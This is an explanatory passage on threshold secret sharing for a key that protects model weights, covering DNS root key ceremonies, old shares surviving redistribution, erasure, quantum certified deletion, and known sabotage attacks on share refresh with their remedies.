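IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* records fourteen of the replacements between October 2017 and February 2025. An officer's account for LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry, confirms that the KSK IANA generated in October 2016 was still in use in April 2025. IANA reissued the officers' cards only twice in the ceremonies listed, in May 2022 and February 2023, so most replacements seem to have happened without a new set of cards.

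The share holders' cards changed even less often. IANA's list shows no reissue between the first ceremony, in June 2010, and 25 April 2024, so the original shares apparently remained valid for almost fourteen years. One holder left in 2017. If a holder who left then had managed to copy their card, the copy would have worked for another six and a half years, but only together with other holders' cards and a backup from one of the sites.

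Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who held a share of the key, died in April 2021. ICANN had no contact details for his family and didn't know where his card was, since his job was to keep its location secret. Davies's team traced relatives through press interviews, and they concluded the card was probably in a New York bank. After months of probate, the family flew there, had a safe deposit box drilled open, and found the card in its tamper-evident bag from 2010. David Lawrence took Kaminsky's place in 2022, apparently at the ceremony on 12 May.

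ICANN could have managed without the card, because six of the seven shares remained and Davies said that recovery needed only four. But the ICANN transcript is marked as not authoritative, and BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* reads the current practice statement as requiring five. If so, Kaminsky's death would have left only one spare share, and losing two more would have made recovery impossible.

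Replacing the whole set of shares required holders for all seven places to meet in person, which the pandemic prevented. Years earlier, Moreau (2010) had asked in *Is this the first ever practically-deployed use of a threshold scheme?* how such a scheme could recover from a published share without a ceremony. The cryptographer Tanja Lange pointed him to redistribution, which the holders can do remotely.

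The records of each ceremony are unusually detailed. For the April 2024 reissue, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) provides the proposed script, a copy annotated with what happened, footage from three cameras, the logs, and the signing computer's operating system with a hash for checking it. Departures from the script are common. The officer who wrote for LACNIC said the April 2025 ceremony was the first in his two years without one.

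A key kept in hardware can still leave the building where it was generated. IANA generated one KSK in Culpeper in October 2016 and imported it in El Segundo the following February, and it moved its 2024 key in the same way. Devices also wear out while the key is still in use. At IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026), staff were due to destroy two HSMs that had entered service in 2019 and 2021. Any organisation that wants to keep its key when it replaces its hardware needs a way to copy the key between devices, and has to control who can make those copies.

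Davies doubted whether the recovery shares were worth keeping. The backups are in the same buildings as the HSMs, and few disasters would destroy all four devices but spare a backup. He suggested storing the backups elsewhere or building a third site, though a third site would also give attackers another target.

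## Whether departed holders can still use their old shares

The recovery shares for the DNS root key stayed valid for almost fourteen years because IANA didn't replace them. Replacing shares without changing the key doesn't make the old ones harmless.

Suppose the company in the toy example has redistributed its key and moved from a 2-of-3 rule to a 3-of-4 rule, so any use of the key should now take three people. The new shares are 46, 66, 5 and 57. Holder 3 resigned before the change and still has the old share, 63, written down. Holder 1 stayed and received a new share, but the old one, 49, is still in a laptop backup. The multipliers for positions 1 and 3 are 3/2 and −1/2, so the two of them can recover the key without a third person by computing (3/2)·49 − (1/2)·63 = 42.

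The pair recover the current master key, which can decrypt every data key wrapped under it, including those for models the company trained after holder 3 left. To decrypt a model, they also need its wrapped data key and encrypted weights. The shares don't provide these, but holder 1 may have access to both at work.

### How much the old holders have to erase

Desmedt and Jajodia state in a corollary to their main theorem that departed holders can't recover the key once a blocking set of the old rule has erased its shares and the subshares its members dealt. Under the 2-of-3 rule, any two holders form a blocking set, so the third doesn't have to erase.

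At most t − 1 old shares may survive, and a leaver's share must be counted as surviving unless the company has it. If holder 3 won't cooperate, holders 1 and 2 must both erase their old shares. Higher thresholds leave more room for mistakes. The table assumes that one holder has left with a share and that each of the others independently fails to erase theirs one time in ten, a rate chosen only for illustration.

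| Old rule | Remaining holders | How many may fail to erase | Chance that an old quorum survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | None | 19% |
| 3-of-5 | 4 | 1 | 5% |
| 4-of-7 | 6 | 2 | 1.6% |

Failures to delete old shares may not be independent. If the company's backup software copies every laptop each night, it could collect all the old shares in one place, even if the holders delete their own copies. The risk also grows with each redistribution, because every old set of shares can reconstruct the same key. With a 3-of-5 rule and one holder leaving each time, ten redistributions would give about a 40% chance that at least one old set still has enough shares to recover the key.

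Subshares need the same care because someone can use them to rebuild the share they came from. In the change to the 3-of-4 rule, holder 1 dealt 57, 75, 6 and 44, and anyone who finds three of these in a folder of sent messages can recover 49. Anyone who has the subshare 57 and holder 1's random numbers, 3 and 5, can also recover it, since 57 − 3 − 5 = 49.

Desmedt and Jajodia state the corollary only for groups made up entirely of people who have left, and they postpone its proof to a later version of their paper. A small example, not from their paper, shows why that limit matters. Under the corollary, holder 1 may keep some subshares as long as they are too few to rebuild 49. Suppose holder 1 erases everything except the 6 meant for new holder 3, then leaves. If new holders 1 and 2 have kept the 57 and 75 that holder 1 sent them, the three subshares together rebuild 49, and combining 49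 with holder 3's 63 gives the key. Only two current holders have taken part, one fewer than the new rule requires. It is safer for all the old holders to erase everything from the old epoch, and for the new holders to erase the subshares they received as soon as they calculate their shares.

### What the proof of security covers

Wong and colleagues cover groups that mix old and new holders, but they consider only shares, not subshares that somebody has kept. Their theorem concerns a thief who has t − 1 old shares and t′ − 1 new ones, where t′ is the new threshold. In the toy example, the thief could have the old share 63 and the new shares 46 and 66.

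The proof shows that these numbers don't determine the key uniquely, which is weaker than showing that the thief learns nothing. The theorem would still hold if the thief had narrowed the key down to two candidates and could try both. The proof also assumes that a system with too few equations has infinitely many solutions, which is true of ordinary numbers but not of arithmetic modulo 97, where there are only 97 possible keys.

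The toy example meets the stronger standard because every key fits its numbers in exactly one way. Wong and colleagues prove that this holds in general, since the equations have exactly one solution for the random coefficients once the key is fixed. So if the holders chose their coefficients uniformly at random, the stolen shares leave every key as likely as before. The same counting works over any number of epochs, because each epoch adds as many unknown coefficients as the largest number of shares a thief can hold from it without reaching a quorum.

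This reasoning fails if the thief learns the random choices of all the old holders who acted. One chose 3 and 5 and the other chose 10 and 2, which together give the new curve its coefficients, −4 and 8. A thief who knew these coefficients could work out the key from new holder 1's share of 46 alone, as 46 + 4 − 8 = 42.

### Why ordinary computers cannot do without erasure

A better protocol can't remove the need to erase old shares. In Herzberg and colleagues' scheme, what an attacker learns in one epoch is useless in the next only if honest machines delete theirs.

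Suppose the holders don't delete their old shares. In the first week, an attacker breaks into holder 1's machine and copies 49. The holders then refresh their shares to 59, 76 and 93, and the company cleans holder 1's machine. In the second week, the attacker breaks into holder 3's machine and finds both the new share, 93, and the old one, 63. The attacker can now compute the key from 49 and 63, even after controlling only one machine at a time, which the refresh protocol is meant to tolerate.

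The same attack works against any protocol that runs on ordinary computers. In the first epoch, a quorum's machines must together contain enough information to use the key, or the honest holders couldn't use it. If the machines never erase anything, they still contain that information years later. An attacker who gains access to them one after another can collect a full quorum's records and do whatever that quorum could have done. Encrypting the old shares doesn't help if the machines also keep the decryption keys.

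A disloyal holder can deliberately keep a copy of an old share. Bartusek and Raizes (2024) point out in *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion* that anyone who obtains an ordinary share can copy and store it, and that the secret's owner can't detect when someone has collected enough shares to recover the secret.

### Shares that nobody can copy

*Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures* (Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to refresh shares using quantum computers, without relying on holders to erase their old ones. It relies on the fact that nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. The method combines one-shot signatures with extractable witness encryption, and the holders still exchange only ordinary messages.

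A one-shot signing key can sign only one message. According to *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (2025), the signer can choose any message, but signing destroys the key. The public key, the message and the signature are all ordinary data. One-shot keys would be impossible on an ordinary computer, because the signer could copy the key before signing.

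Witness encryption locks a message to a condition instead of to someone's key, and anyone who can prove the condition holds can open it. In the extractable version, anyone who can open the message must know such a proof.

A simplified design, which is not the protocol of Cojocaru and colleagues, shows how these tools can replace erasure. Suppose 49 is locked so that it opens only with a signature on the word "open" from holder 1's one-shot key. At the refresh, the other holders send holder 1 new subshares only in return for a signature on the word "refreshed" from the same key. Signing "refreshed" uses up the key, so holder 1 can no longer sign "open", and 49 stays locked even if holder 1 keeps every old file. If holder 1 signs "open" first, the others will notice when the "refreshed" signature doesn't arrive.

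This is a long way from use. Cojocaru and colleagues posted their preprint in May 2026, and cryptographers know of no efficient extractable witness encryption. *Conversable Quantum Fire in the Standard Model* (2026) credits Omri Shmueli and Mark Zhandry with the first one-shot signatures that don't depend on an idealised black box. Their construction relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it does, and which is still far too slow to be practical.

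There has been more progress on key size. *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (2025) describes signing keys whose number of qubits grows only in proportion to the security level, but the proof assumes the black box. A holder would also have to preserve those qubits for a whole epoch, far longer than present quantum memories last. Cojocaru and colleagues also need functional witness encryption if the holders are to use the key without assembling it.

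Certified deletion is a more modest goal. Holders still have to delete their shares, but they can prove they did. In one of Bartusek and Raizes's schemes, the dealer makes ordinary shares such as 49, 56 and 63, then locks each one so that reading it takes both a quantum state and an ordinary key. The dealer gives holder 1 the quantum state for 49 but splits the matching key among all the holders under the same approval rule. Holder 1 can't read 49 alone, and so can't write it down. When the dealer asks for deletion, holder 1 makes a measurement that destroys the state and produces a certificate, which the dealer checks. After that, no one can recover 49, even by later collecting everything else.

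This scheme works for any approval rule in which adding people to a quorum gives another quorum. It assumes that the holders can't pool what they have before they delete their shares. Bartusek and Raizes have another scheme that works only for thresholds. It withstands an attacker who keeps capturing new shares and deleting old ones, as long as the attacker never holds enough undeleted shares for a quorum. Its shares are strings of unentangled qubits, so they should be easier to make than most quantum states.

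Neither scheme suits a master key that a quorum assembles every week, because the members can write the key down, and a certificate that their shares were deleted would not remove that copy. Certified deletion would be more useful for a backup key that nobody has assembled.

*Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) reduces the quantum equipment needed, so that the data's owner needs only an ordinary computer, although whoever stores the data needs a quantum one. The stored state can be measured in two ways. One measurement, combined with the decryption key, reveals the data. The other destroys the data and produces a certificate that anyone can check. The owner can also test whether a copy has leaked without destroying the original. A company could in principle ask a storage provider to prove that it had deleted an old wrapped data key. But the method could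 replace ordinary shares only if each holder's token contained a quantum computer.

### Erasing together when some devices are offline

For now, shares are ordinary data that holders have to delete, and the holders need to agree on when to do it. If some erase their old shares while others keep theirs and reject the new ones, there may not be enough old or new shares left to use the key. The problem is worse when a holder is on holiday or keeps a spare share in a safe.

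*Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, by Kondi, Magri and colleagues, studies this for devices that jointly sign cryptocurrency payments. Earlier refresh protocols need either everyone online or an honest majority among those who take part, which requires about twice as many devices online as signing does. Kondi and colleagues want a refresh to work with only as many devices as it takes to sign, while the others catch up later. They also require "unanimous erasure", which means that all the honest devices agree on whether the refresh succeeded, and so on whether to erase their old shares.

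Under a 2-of-n rule, two online devices can refresh the shares while the others are offline by attaching the refresh to a payment. They privately agree on a random change to the shares while signing the transaction. They also sign a message that ties the change to a random value in the transaction's signature, and leave it for the offline devices. If a transaction with that value appears on the public ledger, every device applies the change and erases its old share. If it never appears, all devices keep their old shares. A dishonest device can stop the refresh but can't make the others disagree about it. An offline device can miss any number of refreshes and still catch up. In tests on small Amazon cloud servers, the refresh added less than 25% to the computing time for a signature and 200 bytes of traffic. A company protecting model weights has no payments to post, so it would need another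 record that every holder can read and nobody can alter.

For general t-of-n rules, Kondi and colleagues prove that unanimous erasure is impossible when only t devices take part and t − 1 of them may be dishonest, even with a ledger. Under a 3-of-4 rule with one device offline, two of the three online devices might be dishonest and vanish after the refresh. The third can't tell this from a normal refresh, so its own records must be enough to bring the offline device up to date. An attacker who has captured the third device and earlier copied the offline device's old share could then calculate the offline device's new share. Breaking into one more device would give the attacker a quorum. This attack doesn't arise under a 2-of-n rule, because capturing both devices already gives the attacker a quorum.

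Companies with a threshold of three or more must therefore either have more people online for a refresh or accept that some refreshes will fail. Any device that hasn't caught up still has an old share, which counts towards the t − 1 that may survive.

Some commercial software also delays erasing old shares. Silence Laboratories' *keyrefresh reconcile*, part of the documentation for its key-sharing software, describes a device that stores its new share beside the old one until an exchange with a cloud service confirms the change. If something interrupts the exchange, the device keeps using the old share. The company claims that a share captured before the refresh is useless afterwards, but this is true only if the thief can't also get enough of the other old shares, including any that the cloud service has failed to delete.

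### What each approach has to destroy

Other methods besides redistribution also depend on destroying something. The table shows what an old quorum could still do after each kind of change if it kept its shares.

| Change | What the old quorum needs besides its shares | What the company must destroy | What is enough to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribute the same master key | Any wrapped data key and any copy of the encrypted weights | Old shares and subshares at a blocking set | t surviving old shares |
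| Make a new master key and re-wrap | An old wrapped data key and any copy of the encrypted weights | Every old wrapped data key | One surviving copy |
| Also make a new data key and re-encrypt | An old wrapped data key and an old copy of the encrypted weights | Every old copy of the encrypted weights, or every old wrapped data key | One surviving copy of each |

With redistribution, up to t − 1 old shares can survive without harm, but re-wrapping requires that no old encrypted copy remain within the old quorum's reach. Those copies, unlike a leaver's shares, should be on systems the company controls. Kalai and Raizes note that a dishonest storage server can copy an encrypted file undetected, so even on its own systems the company can show only that it deleted the copies it knew about.

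A wrapped data key is also small enough to end up in a log file, a configuration archive or an email, whereas two terabytes of weights are harder to copy unnoticed and easier to find. Companies usually store the wrapped data key beside the encrypted files, so each backup of the weights also contains an old wrapped key. To destroy every old wrapped key, a company that does this has to go through every old backup, as it would after re-encryption. A company that expects to re-wrap often has a good reason to store its wrapped keys separately.

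Of the three changes, only re-encryption helps against someone who has copied the data key itself, and only if that person can't reach an old copy of the files.

Old shares are still worth protecting after a company re-wraps its data key. Suppose holder 3 leaves with their share, 63, and a copy of the old wrapped data key, the pair 221 and 252. The company re-wraps the data key under its new master key, 88, and tells holders 1 and 2 that their old shares no longer matter. If holder 3 later finds holder 1's old share, 49, on a discarded laptop, the two shares give the old master key, 42, which unwraps the data key, 13. The data key still opens the current weight files, because re-wrapping left them unchanged. If holders 1 and 2 had erased their shares, holder 3's copy of the wrapped key would have been useless. A company that re-wraps should both erase old shares and delete old wrapped keys,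 because either step protects the data key if the other fails.

Moving to hardware avoids the need to erase credentials, since a departed approver's token reveals nothing about the master key. But old administrator cards and an old backup tape may still be enough to recover everything.

### Cards, witnesses and marked shares

The best practical protection is to keep each share on a smart card that never reveals it. With threshold decryption, holder 1's card can receive the number c and return c⁴⁹ without revealing 49, so holder 1 can't copy the share. When holder 1 leaves, the company takes back the card and destroys it. This works only if the card's maker is trustworthy and nobody has exported the share for a backup.

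Redistribution requires a card that can do more than raise numbers to a secret power. The card must also choose a random curve, calculate the subshares and encrypt each one directly for a new holder's card. If it displayed 57, 75 and 6 for holder 1 to forward, holder 1 could rebuild the share, 49, from them. Re-wrapping needs none of this, because the old cards only have to unwrap the data key one last time.

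How much a witnessed destruction proves depends on whether the share could have been copied beforehand. Shredding a card that can't release its share is much stronger evidence that no copy remains than shredding a sheet of paper, which someone may have photographed. Tamper-evident packaging helps with cards that can be read. Dan Kaminsky's card for the DNS root key was still in its sealed bag from 2010 when his family found it, which suggests that nobody had read it since. The witnesses need to see only a blocking set's cards destroyed, so the company can often do this with current staff, without relying on the person who has left.

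Traceable secret sharing aims to deter holders from selling their shares. *Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) describes schemes that can prove whose shares were leaked when a group smaller than the threshold offers its shares for sale. The sellers may hide their shares inside a program that recovers the key when the buyer supplies the missing ones. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) extended tracing to approval rules that no threshold can express, and *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) continues that work.

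Tracing could discourage holder 3 from selling 63 alone. It does little about the pair at the start of this section, because holders 1 and 3 can recover the key, 42, and sell that instead, and the key doesn't show whose shares produced it. Tracing also doesn't stop a buyer from using the share before anyone traces it. It works best against a leaver who is short of a quorum, wants money and still has something to lose.

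### Evidence that holders erase

In these protocols, erasure is an instruction or an assumption. Desmedt and Jajodia's corollary describes what follows if enough holders erase their shares, and Kondi and colleagues guarantee only that devices agree about erasing. Neither result shows that deleted shares are unrecoverable, or that a person told to delete a share does so. Cojocaru and colleagues cite the difficulty of secure erasure in practice as the reason for their work. The claim by Silence Laboratories is a vendor's description of its own product.

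A company could get better evidence by rehearsing with worthless keys. It would share a test master key among the real holders, on the devices they normally use, and wrap a test data key with it. After redistributing the master key and asking everyone to erase old shares and subshares, it would give an independent examiner the holders' devices, their sent messages and the company's backups. The examiner would count the old shares that could still be recovered or rebuilt from subshares, and add one for each person who had left without returning a card. If the total was t or more, the erasure had failed. The examiner would also look for copies of the old wrapped data key that remained after re-wrapping.

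Similar rehearsals at several companies would show which kind of deletion fails more often. If examiners regularly found a quorum of old shares but seldom an old wrapped key, that would favour re-wrapping after every departure. If they often found old wrapped keys in backups but no old shares on the holders' devices, redistribution would be the better choice, at least for companies whose leavers are always too few to form a quorum.

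## Whether a hand-over can be sabotaged or go wrong

Erasing old shares protects the key from people who have left, but it also means the company can't go back to those shares if the new ones turn out to be wrong. A dishonest holder, a software bug or a lost message can each make the new shares wrong.

### A correct sharing of the wrong number

Desmedt and Jajodia's redistribution protocol assumes that the old holders are honest. In the toy move from a 2-of-3 rule to a 3-of-4 rule, holder 1 had the share 49 and dealt subshares from the curve 49 + 3x + 5x². Suppose the company has just dismissed holder 1, who deals from 50 + 3x + 5x² instead. The new holders receive 58, 76, 7 and 45, combine them with holder 2's honest subshares, and end up with the shares 48, 68, 7 and 59. Any three of these give the same shared key, 44 instead of 42, so the new holders don't notice the error until they next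 try to unwrap the data key. By then the old shares may be gone.

Feldman's commitments alone don't reveal this. Holder 1 publishes 16⁵⁰, 16³ and 16⁵, which are 325, 206 and 221 modulo 389. New holder 1 checks the subshare 58 by comparing 16⁵⁸ with 325·206·221. Both are 335 modulo 389, so the check passes. In a refresh, the check worked because everyone knew that the constant term had to be zero, but here it should be holder 1's share, which the new holders have never seen.

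Wong and Wing (2001), in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution*, identified the gap and gave two conditions that together close it:

- The subshares that each old holder deals must be a correct sharing of a single number.
- The numbers that the acting old holders have shared must combine to give the key.

Wong and colleagues later proved that if both conditions hold, every new quorum recovers the original key. Their proof uses the same reordering of sums as Desmedt and Jajodia's.

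Feldman's check enforces only the condition on subshares. To check the other condition, the new holders need a commitment to the key, which is 16⁴² = 25. They take each old holder's commitment to the number being shared, raise it to that holder's multiplier, and multiply the results. The product should equal the commitment to the key. If holder 1 is honest, the commitments are 16⁴⁹ = 385 and 16⁵⁶ = 94, and 385²/94 is 25. If holder 1 publishes 325, the result is 176 and the new holders reject the hand-over. If holder 1 publishes the honest 385 but still deals 58, Feldman's check fails because 335 doesn't match 337.

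The key check tests only the combination of the holders' values. If holder 2 also lied and shared 58 instead of 56, the two errors would cancel, since 2·50 − 58 = 42. This would do no harm, because the new shares would still encode the right key.

Wong and colleagues found the same gap in a scheme by Yair Frankel and colleagues for refreshing shared RSA keys. Its checks are sound while the holders stay the same, because each holder keeps commitments from the previous round. New holders don't have these commitments, so they have to trust what the old holders tell them.

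### Finding the liar

A failed check shows that somebody lied, but not who. The new holders get the key's commitment, 25, from the old holders, who might lie about that too. If fewer than t old holders are dishonest, every quorum has at least one honest member, who will contradict a false value. But dishonest members may outnumber honest ones in the quorum, so the new holders can't settle the disagreement by a vote. In Wong and colleagues' protocol, the new holders start again with a different quorum.

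Under a 3-of-5 rule with two dishonest holders, only one of the ten possible trios is entirely honest, so the new holders may have to restart up to nine times. With one dishonest holder, they may have to restart up to six times. For a t-of-n rule with t − 1 dishonest holders, the maximum is C(n, t) − C(n − t + 1, t), where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t people from n. This gives 246 restarts for a 5-of-10 rule and 352,715 for an 11-of-21 rule. Computers could restart 246 times, but a company that gathers its holders in a secure room for each attempt could not.

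Wong and colleagues trace the difficulty to the lack of a trusted place to look up the commitments. A company can provide one. Suppose that when the holders first received their shares on the line 42 + 7x, the company recorded 16⁴² = 25 and 16⁷ = 171 where nobody could alter them. Anyone can then calculate that holder 1's commitment should be 25·171 = 385 and holder 2's should be 25·171² = 94. Holder 1's 325 doesn't match, so the new holders can replace holder 1 with holder 3 after one failed attempt.

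*Pivot* (2026), a design for a service that computes with a shared key, warns of the same attack and uses a similar defence. Old holders must prove that they are sharing their real values, and new holders sign a certificate for the commitments to their new shares. The next group of holders can check against that certificate.

### Dishonest newcomers and future computers

Wong and colleagues assume that all the new holders are honest. Every new holder has to announce "commit" before anyone stores a new share, so a single "abort" stops the change. Gupta and Gopinath (2006), in *An extended verifiable secret redistribution protocol for archival systems*, considered this assumption unrealistic and extended the protocol so that only a majority of the new holders have to be trustworthy. A company chooses its new holders, so it has some control over how trustworthy they are. But someone must still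 decide what to do when one new holder reports a bad subshare and the others don't.

The published value 25 creates a different kind of risk, because even with real key sizes, a large enough quantum computer could work back from it to 42. An attacker could record the value now and wait for such a computer. This matters if the holders are sharing an AES key. Quantum computers threaten AES much less, so the published value could become the easiest way to find the key. For an ElGamal key pair there is no added risk, since 25 is already the public half.

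Pedersen commitments avoid this problem. The holder publishes 16ᵏ multiplied by a second public number raised to a random power. For each possible key, some random power would have produced the same published value, so no computer can find the key from it. In *Long Live The Honey Badger*, Yurek, Xiang and colleagues add a random value of this kind to an existing protocol because the plain commitment would reveal information about any secret that isn't random. A cheat could use a quantum computer to help pass a Pedersen check, but only if they had one at the time of the hand-over. The holders should also send subshares over channels that can withstand quantum attack, since anyone who recorded and later decrypted enough subshares could rebuild the key without using the commitments.

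### Checks that undo a refresh

A check can also reveal what a refresh is meant to hide. In *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes*, Nikov, Nikova and Preneel (2007) studied schemes that cannot use Feldman's commitments because they are meant to withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power. Each holder instead has a polynomial derived from a larger polynomial in two variables, so any two holders can compare a value that both should know. Only the value of a holder's polynomial at zero is needed to recover the key, so that value serves as an ordinary share.

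Stinson and Wei designed a refresh for such a scheme in which each holder broadcasts part of their zero-sharing to prove that it leaves the key unchanged. Paolo D'Arco and Stinson then noticed that the broadcast also reveals how much each ordinary share changes. In the toy refresh, this would be like announcing the total line, 10x. A thief who had copied 49 from holder 1 could add 10 to get the new share, 59, even after the company had cleaned holder 1's machine, and then go after holder 2's share.

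D'Arco and Stinson proposed two repairs, and Nikov and colleagues broke both. One gives each holder two polynomials instead of one, but the broadcast still reveals the change in one of them. The other stops the broadcasts and has each holder keep a running total of past changes for use in later checks. For example, holder 1 has the share 59 and the total 10 after the first refresh. A thief who copies both subtracts 10 and gets the original share, 49. If a second refresh adds 4x, holder 2 then has the share 84 and the total 14. The thief copies these too and calculates 84 − 2·14 = 56, holder 2's original share. The two original shares give the key, however many refreshes came between the break-ins.

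Nikov and colleagues' own repair changes the form of the zero-sharings so that holders can compare values without a broadcast or a running total. But a t-of-n scheme then withstands only t − 2 captured holders instead of t − 1, so a 3-of-5 rule is safe against one captured holder and a 2-of-3 rule is safe against none.

They also tried redistributing the key to the same holders, and described two protocols that fail in much the same way. They knew of no protocol of this type that withstands both unlimited computing power and an attacker who moves between holders. All the schemes they broke remain secure against an attacker who doesn't move. The attacks also don't apply to protocols that rely on Feldman's commitments. Nikov and colleagues report that redistribution needs no extra allowance in those protocols. For a master key that already depends on ElGamal, there is little reason to use these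 more delicate schemes.

### Holders who erase too soon

The worst failures in deployed software have come from the last step, when holders replace their old shares. In *Attacks to deployed threshold signatures*, Aumasson and Shlomovitz (2020) told a NIST workshop that they had found attacks on software used by leading organisations, including major cryptocurrency exchanges. In *Attacking Threshold Wallets*, Aumasson and Shlomovits (2021) describe one called "Forget & Forgive".

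In the vulnerable code, each holder checked the subshares they received. If all were valid, the holder calculated a new share and overwrote the old one. Otherwise, the holder stopped and kept the old share. Because each holder decided separately, an attacker could send valid subshares to some holders and invalid ones to others, leaving the group divided between old and new shares.

In the toy refresh from 49, 56 and 63 to 59, 76 and 93, suppose holder 3 sends holder 1 a good subshare and holder 2 a bad one. Holder 1 replaces 49 with 59, while holder 2 stops and keeps 56. When those two try to use the key, they get 2·59 − 56 = 62 instead of 42. Holder 3, who has kept both 63 and 93, can recover the key with either of them, since (3·59 − 93)/2 = 42 and 3·56 − 2·63 = 42. Holder 3 can't use the key alone, but could demand money from the other two because they now need holder 3 to use it.

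A single dishonest participant can sabotage a hand-over, even if the protocol was designed to tolerate several. According to Aumasson and Shlomovits, an outsider who can corrupt selected messages on the network can sometimes do the same. If the company has no backup, the key may be lost for good.

The library's developers added a final round in which the new holders send acknowledgements to both the old and new groups. Nobody saves anything to disk until they have an acknowledgement from every other new holder. Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING’s Threshold ECDSA Library* (2021) found that the Dutch bank ING had implemented this remedy correctly, but that the remedy could still fail and might make things worse.

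Suppose A, B, C and D share a key under a 3-of-4 rule and want to add E, keeping the threshold at three. E is dishonest, and sends an acknowledgement to A and B but a refusal to C and D. A and B then replace their old shares with the new ones, while C and D keep their old shares and discard the new ones. Old and new shares can't be combined, so neither pair has the three matching shares it needs. E has a new share, so A and B can use the key with E's help.

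Kudelski Security attributes the problem to the protocol's assumption of a reliable broadcast channel, on which everyone receives the same message from a given sender. Sending each person a separate message doesn't guarantee this, because the sender can vary the messages. The security proof is valid under that assumption, but the software that calls the library has to provide the channel. A trusted relay would work, and a company usually has something suitable, such as a log that all the holders can read but none can edit.

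### Raising the threshold unnoticed

A holder can also damage a shared key while the group is creating it. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* describes a flaw in the usual method, in which the holders add up random polynomials. The sum has the same degree as the highest-degree polynomial contributed, so a holder who uses a higher degree than agreed raises the threshold for everyone.

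In the toy replacement, three new holders picked 50 + 3x, 71 + 5x and 64 + 4x, giving shares 3, 15 and 27 of the new key, 88. If holder 3 picks 64 + 4x + 2x² instead, the shares become 5, 23 and 45. Holders 1 and 2 now get 2·5 − 23, which is 84 modulo 97, and recovering 88 takes all three shares. Holder 3, who knows about the extra term, can subtract 2 from holder 1's share and 18 from their own, and recover the key with holder 1 alone. If holder 3 had added a term in x³, the honest holders would need four shares, but only three exist.

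Feldman's check finds nothing wrong because all the subshares agree with the published commitments. The number of commitments reveals the problem, because holder 3 has to publish three where a straight line needs only two. The remedy is to count them and stop if there are too many or too few.

Trail of Bits noticed the problem while reviewing code from the company Chainflip that already included this check. They then found ten other codebases without it, including the reference implementation of FROST and the Zcash Foundation's version. They wrote to the maintainers on 3 January 2024. Seven replied to that first message, and four of these said they had fixed the flaw or planned to. The later frost-core flaw, CVE-2025-58359, is a separate bug in which a refresh accepted the wrong threshold.

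Trail of Bits warns that the same trick could make a key unrecoverable in most redistribution schemes built on Feldman's method. That would be worse, because the key would already be protecting something valuable. They found no redistribution software with the flaw.

### Confirm, test, then erase

These failures suggest an order of work for any redistribution.

1. The new holders check their subshares, the number of commitments, and the combined commitment against the company's record of the key's public half.
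2. Each new holder posts a signed confirmation in a log that every old and new holder can read. If one is missing or negative, everyone discards the new shares.
3. The new holders test their shares while the old ones still exist.
4. The old holders erase their shares and subshares, and record that they have done so.

A dishonest newcomer can delay the change but can't lock anybody out, because the company still has a full set of old shares and can drop that person and start again.

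The new holders can do much of the testing without assembling the key. In the toy example, the new shares are 46, 66, 5 and 57. Each holder raises 16 to the power of their share, which gives 321, 76, 221 and 337. Holders 1, 2 and 3 then combine their values, using their usual multipliers as exponents, and holders 2, 3 and 4 do the same. Both trios should get 25. If they do, all four shares lie on one curve of the right degree with the right key. This also detects a threshold that is too high, which a test by all four holders together would miss.

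A correct published value doesn't prove that someone's device has saved the share properly, so the same two trios should also restart their devices and unwrap a worthless test key, using the method they will use for the real one.

Testing the new shares before erasing the old ones carries a security risk, because both the old and new quorums can use the key until the old holders erase their shares. A company that distrusts a leaver therefore has reason to finish within hours. Waiting for every holder to return from holiday leaves the old quorum able to use the key for weeks.

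### Hand-overs among machines that fail or stall

Other protocols are designed for groups of servers, called committees, in which some members may crash, lie or respond slowly while the key is moving. If a committee can withstand up to f faulty members, any f + 1 shares are enough to use the key.

*Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing* (Schultz, 2007) describes MPSS, a protocol designed to avoid the restarts in Wong and colleagues' protocol, which could make communication grow exponentially with the number of holders. In MPSS, the old members propose random polynomials that disguise their shares in transit, and a coordinator chooses which proposals to use. Members can make accusations that others can verify without learning any secrets. The members then agree on the result, and replace the coordinator if it is faulty. MPSS can also change the threshold. Schultz suggests that a newly discovered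 weakness in Windows, for example, might justify a higher threshold until Microsoft fixes it.

Schultz also describes an attack that matters for staff who are away during a hand-over. An attacker cuts one machine off from the others and tricks it into revealing its secrets without breaking into it. He shows that preventing this requires forward-secure signatures, whose signing keys change over time so that a key stolen today can't sign messages for an earlier period.

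*CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a polynomial in two variables to reduce the traffic. It is designed to resist an attacker who controls f members of the old committee and f members of the new one. If both committees used the same sharing, the attacker would have 2f shares, and f + 1 would be enough to recover the key. CHURP therefore raises the threshold to 2f + 1 during the hand-over.

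Suppose three members can withstand one faulty member, and the key, 42, is the value at x = 0 and y = 0 of

B(x, y) = 42 + 7x + 5y + 3y² + 2xy + xy²

modulo 97. Each member has the slice of B for their own x. Member 1 has 49 + 7y + 4y², member 2 has 56 + 9y + 5y², and member 3 has 63 + 11y + 6y². Setting y to 0 gives the familiar shares 49, 56 and 63, so any two members can use the key.

1. The members cut the polynomial the other way. To bring in a replacement for member 3, members 1 and 2 calculate their slices at y = 3 and send the newcomer the results, 9 and 31. The line through those two points is 84 + 22x, so the newcomer's reduced share is 84. The other two new members get 50 and 64 in the same way. The three reduced shares lie on 42 + 5y + 3y², so it now takes three of them to recover the key.
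2. The new members jointly add a random polynomial in x and y that is zero at x = 0 and y = 0. This replaces every share without changing the key.
3. The new members exchange values again and return to slices of the original kind, so that any two members can use the key.

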